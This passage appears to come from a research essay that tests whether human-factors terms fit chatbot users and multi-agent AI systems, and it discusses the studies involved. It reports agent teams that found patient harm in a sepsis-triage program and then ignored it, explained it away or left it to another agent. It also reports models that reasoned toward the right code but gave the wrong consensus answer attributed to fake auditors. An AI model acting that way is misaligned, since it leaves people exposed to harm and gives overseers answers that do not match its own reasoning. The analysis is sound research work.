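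None of these figures measures scrutiny. A person who spent a minute checking the chatbot's arithmetic and missed the mistake counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading it. Shaw and Nave counted it as cognitive offloading when people rejected the chatbot's answer and gave the right one, but someone who ignores bad advice and solves the question herself has handed over very little. A fairer measure would record how long people studied the chatbot's reply and whether they attempted the question before or after reading it.

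Researchers could check for a jangle by giving the same people both a flight simulation with a faulty aid and a set of questions with a faulty chatbot. If the people who follow the aid's wrong instructions are also the ones who copy the chatbot's wrong answers, the two terms probably describe one tendency. Both scores would contain some chance variation, which makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The usual correction is

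true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If both scores had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.65 would imply a true correlation of about 0.93, which would make separate names hard to justify. An observed correlation of 0.2 would imply a true correlation of about 0.29, which would suggest that people can be prone to one without the other. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender. This finding does little to distinguish the two ideas, because trust is also part of the leading model of complacency and automation bias.

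### What other experiments add

No direct replication or detailed scholarly critique of Shaw and Nave's experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but several related studies bear on whether using the term leads to any new predictions.

Shaw and Nave used feedback partly to distinguish surrender from ordinary trust. If people defer to an AI because they think it is accurate, seeing its mistakes should make them defer less. Feedback and payment together reduced how often people followed wrong answers from 80% to 58%, as expected if their deference came from trust. Some deference remained, but people had little experience to learn from, since each had the chatbot for only six questions and could expect about three wrong answers.

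Jones and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by having people discuss five questions with an AI assistant that had been told which answer to argue for. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, those figures were 38% and 48%. People still seem to judge an AI to some extent, but they may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one without outside evidence. Jones and colleagues were able to explain this using research on trust and advice. They also found that people trusted AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65% of the time), so older research on human advisers may underestimate the problem.

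Marcoccia and colleagues extended the idea of surrender to the willingness to say "I don't know", which Shaw and Nave had not measured. In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the AI's answer appeared unprompted and no money was at stake, the figure fell from 35% to 1%. Earlier research on automation barely covered this effect, perhaps because operators such as pilots cannot decline their task. Still, the result does not require a new term, because it can be described in signal detection terms as a relaxed criterion for answering. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people relaxed it because they trusted the AI, because having an answer made it easier to commit to one, or because fluent text removed their doubts.

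The best evidence for a new prediction comes from research on learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they retained, whereas calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved effort without such a loss. Its explanation is that students with a calculator still had to work out how to solve a problem, while AI let them leave that reasoning to the machine. Automation bias mainly predicts mistakes when a machine is wrong, so it does not obviously predict that students will learn less when the machine is right.

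This counts in favour of the new term, but Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they do not practise predicts the same result. The study also infers surrender from the pattern of results. A better test would give all students the same AI and require half of them to explain each solution in their own words before moving on. If surrender causes the loss, the students who explain the solutions should remember more, even if they receive just as many answers.

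"Cognitive surrender" is a reasonable name for a hypothesis about why people make commission errors with chatbots, but researchers have not shown that it is a separate phenomenon. The term would be most useful if limited to cases where people adopt an answer without examining it and later mistake it for their own thinking. It would not cover a supervisor who approves an agent's command after a glance, because she knows the agent proposed it. "Automation bias" is a better term for her error if she took the agent's proposal as evidence that the command was safe.

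### Responsibility and "the loop"

"AI-induced human responsibility" has been measured more directly. Nyilasy and colleagues gave this name to their finding, based on rating scales, that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI rather than another person. Diffusion of responsibility would not have predicted this. The closest older term, "moral crumple zone", concerns blame that other people place on an operator, but Nyilasy and colleagues found that people also rated themselves as more responsible.

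The word "induced" suggests that an AI makes people feel more responsible than they would alone, but none of the studies made that comparison. A plainer name, such as "the AI-teammate effect on responsibility ratings", would be clumsy but would avoid that suggestion.

Terms for supervision itself are less settled. *Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that universities, governments and companies have not clearly defined how people should oversee AI or work with it. It argues that writers use "human-in-the-loop" and "human-AI teaming" inconsistently, which leaves readers unsure what kind of oversight is meant. In one common usage, a person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. But people also use "in the loop" for any human involvement.

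Using one term for different kinds of oversight is a jingle error. Suppose a company promises to keep a human in the loop for an AI agent that sends emails to customers. It could have someone approve every email, watch the emails go out with a stop button at hand, or read a sample each Friday. Only the first guarantees that a person has a chance to stop a harmful email before it is sent. If different studies use "human-in-the-loop" for all three, the company would learn little about any one of them from the studies' average result.

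More variants of "in the loop" would not solve this problem. A description of an oversight arrangement should state what the supervisor sees, when she sees it and what she can still change. "Approves each email before it is sent" is longer than "in the loop", but a reader can tell from it which errors the supervisor could catch.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Researchers have also begun to apply these terms to AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One agent acted as project manager, divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

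In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money.

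Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap, at about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour in one team therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in another.

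Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which they defined by behaviour, as agents in a team failing to prevent a harm that they would prevent alone. They had another AI model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. If these steps explain why single agents did better, their advantage should shrink among runs that took the same steps.

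| Steps that the comparison takes into account | Single agent's advantage in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---:|
| None | 24 percentage points |
| Testing | 18 |
| Testing and discovering harm | 17 |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 4 |

The three steps together account for 84% of the advantage. Teams tested less and discovered harm less often, but most of the drop came at the last step, where they were less likely to act on the harm. Some agents ignored the harm, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. In the news task, the same steps consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

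This analysis is better at describing how the teams failed than at explaining why. An agent that tries to make the program catch more sepsis cases will usually succeed to some extent, so attempted fixes would be expected to correlate with better scores. The model that read the records also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

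Srinivasan and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation. Each coder had instructions to write one part of the program, and developers train agents to follow instructions closely. In the seizure experiment, every witness was free to help, and only the number of other witnesses changed. A coder in the team had both more colleagues and a narrower job than an agent working alone, so either could have caused the difference in behavior.

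The attempted remedies offer some evidence against that simpler explanation. In one version, every coder was told it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. This did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Making one coder the safety lead, with power to change any file, worked better, and the most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements for the system. If narrow instructions were the whole problem, broadening everyone's instructions should have helped about as much as broadening one agent's. But the comparison is imperfect, because the safety lead had to make sure the system was safe, while coders in the first version only had to fix problems they saw, so the lead had more reason to look for them.

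"Diffusion of responsibility" already has more than one meaning in this field. Srinivasan and colleagues contrast their definition with that of Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, who use the term for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented. A team could fit Naumov and Tao's definition even if its members were no less likely to act than they would be alone. Treating results based on the two definitions as evidence about the same thing would be another jingle error.

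### "Cognitive loafing" in language models

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report what they call "cognitive loafing" in language models. A model had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among log entries, and the prompt also contained a wrong code. Some versions of the prompt stated that a team of named AI auditors, who did not exist, would correct any mistakes in the model's answer. When the team had two or more auditors, the prompt also stated that they had all agreed on the wrong code.

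In one set of tests, GPT-5.4 gave the right code every time with no auditors but only 23% of the time with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, and the auditors never led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to adopt the wrong code.

These results look more like conformity than loafing. If models slackened because somebody else would correct their mistakes, one auditor should have been enough to lower accuracy, since in the classic experiments on people most of the lost effort came with the first companion. But mentioning a single auditor, who had not endorsed the wrong code, changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and test material. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set of material, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Otherwise, accuracy collapsed only when the auditors supposedly agreed on a wrong answer. Shehata and Li also attribute the collapse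 to anticipated consensus rather than the mere presence of others.

They measured loafing by how often a model adopted the wrong code, which does not show how much work it did. Their data on the models' reasoning suggest something other than loafing. When GPT-5.4 was right only 23% of the time, its written reasoning still cited a large share of the facts needed for the correct answer (a score of 0.68 out of 1). It had apparently done much of the work and then reported the group's answer. A person who solves a puzzle but gives the wrong answer to agree with her colleagues is conforming rather than loafing.

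### Naming a behaviour and claiming its cause

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) borrows more carefully from research on people. Three small language models repeatedly called a software tool that failed at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. Based on vigilance research, Mao expected the models to write longer explanations of failures as these became rarer and more surprising, then much shorter ones once failures were too rare to stand out.

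Models that had to explain each failure immediately wrote their longest explanations, averaging 28 words, when one call in 20 failed. The average fell to between 17 and 19 words at the three lowest failure rates, a smaller drop than the collapse Mao had expected. This pattern did not appear under other instructions. Mao says that vigilance research supplied only the hypothesis, and that nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to the attention and physiology behind a human vigilance decrement.

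Even so, the comparison with vigilance is loose. Mao changed how rare the failures were, so the low-prevalence effect is the closer human parallel. Word counts also do not show whether a model noticed a failure, and a short explanation can be good. But Mao does not claim that models get bored or tired, so these problems affect only the choice of hypothesis and measure.

It helps to separate a name for a behaviour from a claim about its cause. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the ideas of omission and commission errors to a language model that uses another program to look for security flaws. The model makes an omission error if it overlooks flaws that the program did not report, and a commission error if it accepts the program's wrong reports. Neither name implies that the model wants to save effort. "Loafing" and "diffusion of responsibility" are harder to use neutrally, because most readers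 will take them as explanations.

| Term | Behaviour that would justify the name in an AI agent | Further evidence needed to claim a cause like the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | It does less work on a shared task than on the same task alone | It does less because its contribution seems dispensable or nobody will evaluate it |
| Diffusion of responsibility | It acts on a problem alone but not when other agents could act | The other agents' ability to act makes the difference, and not a narrower job |
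| Vigilance decrement | It detects a smaller share of errors later in a long run | It attends less or requires more evidence, and has not simply lost earlier instructions in a growing record |
| Automation bias | It accepts wrong output from a tool that it would have caught alone | It uses the output in place of its own check, and not because its instructions tell it to trust the tool |

Bystander research gives reason to try naming one responsible agent, and doing so helped in Srinivasan's teams. But this remedy may work for different reasons in people and models. A person with sole responsibility may act because she would feel guilty or expect blame if she didn't, while an agent may act because its instructions now include the task. If so, a rule that one agent must test the complete program might work just as well without mentioning responsibility, and a warning about blame might do nothing.

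Experimenters could test this by giving every agent the whole task, the same tools and the same instructions, and changing only how many other agents it believes are working on the problem. If agents fix fewer of the harms they discover when they believe the team is larger, their behaviour would closely match the human bystander effect. If believed team size makes no difference, narrow job descriptions probably caused the teams' failures, and "diffusion of responsibility" would be the wrong explanation.
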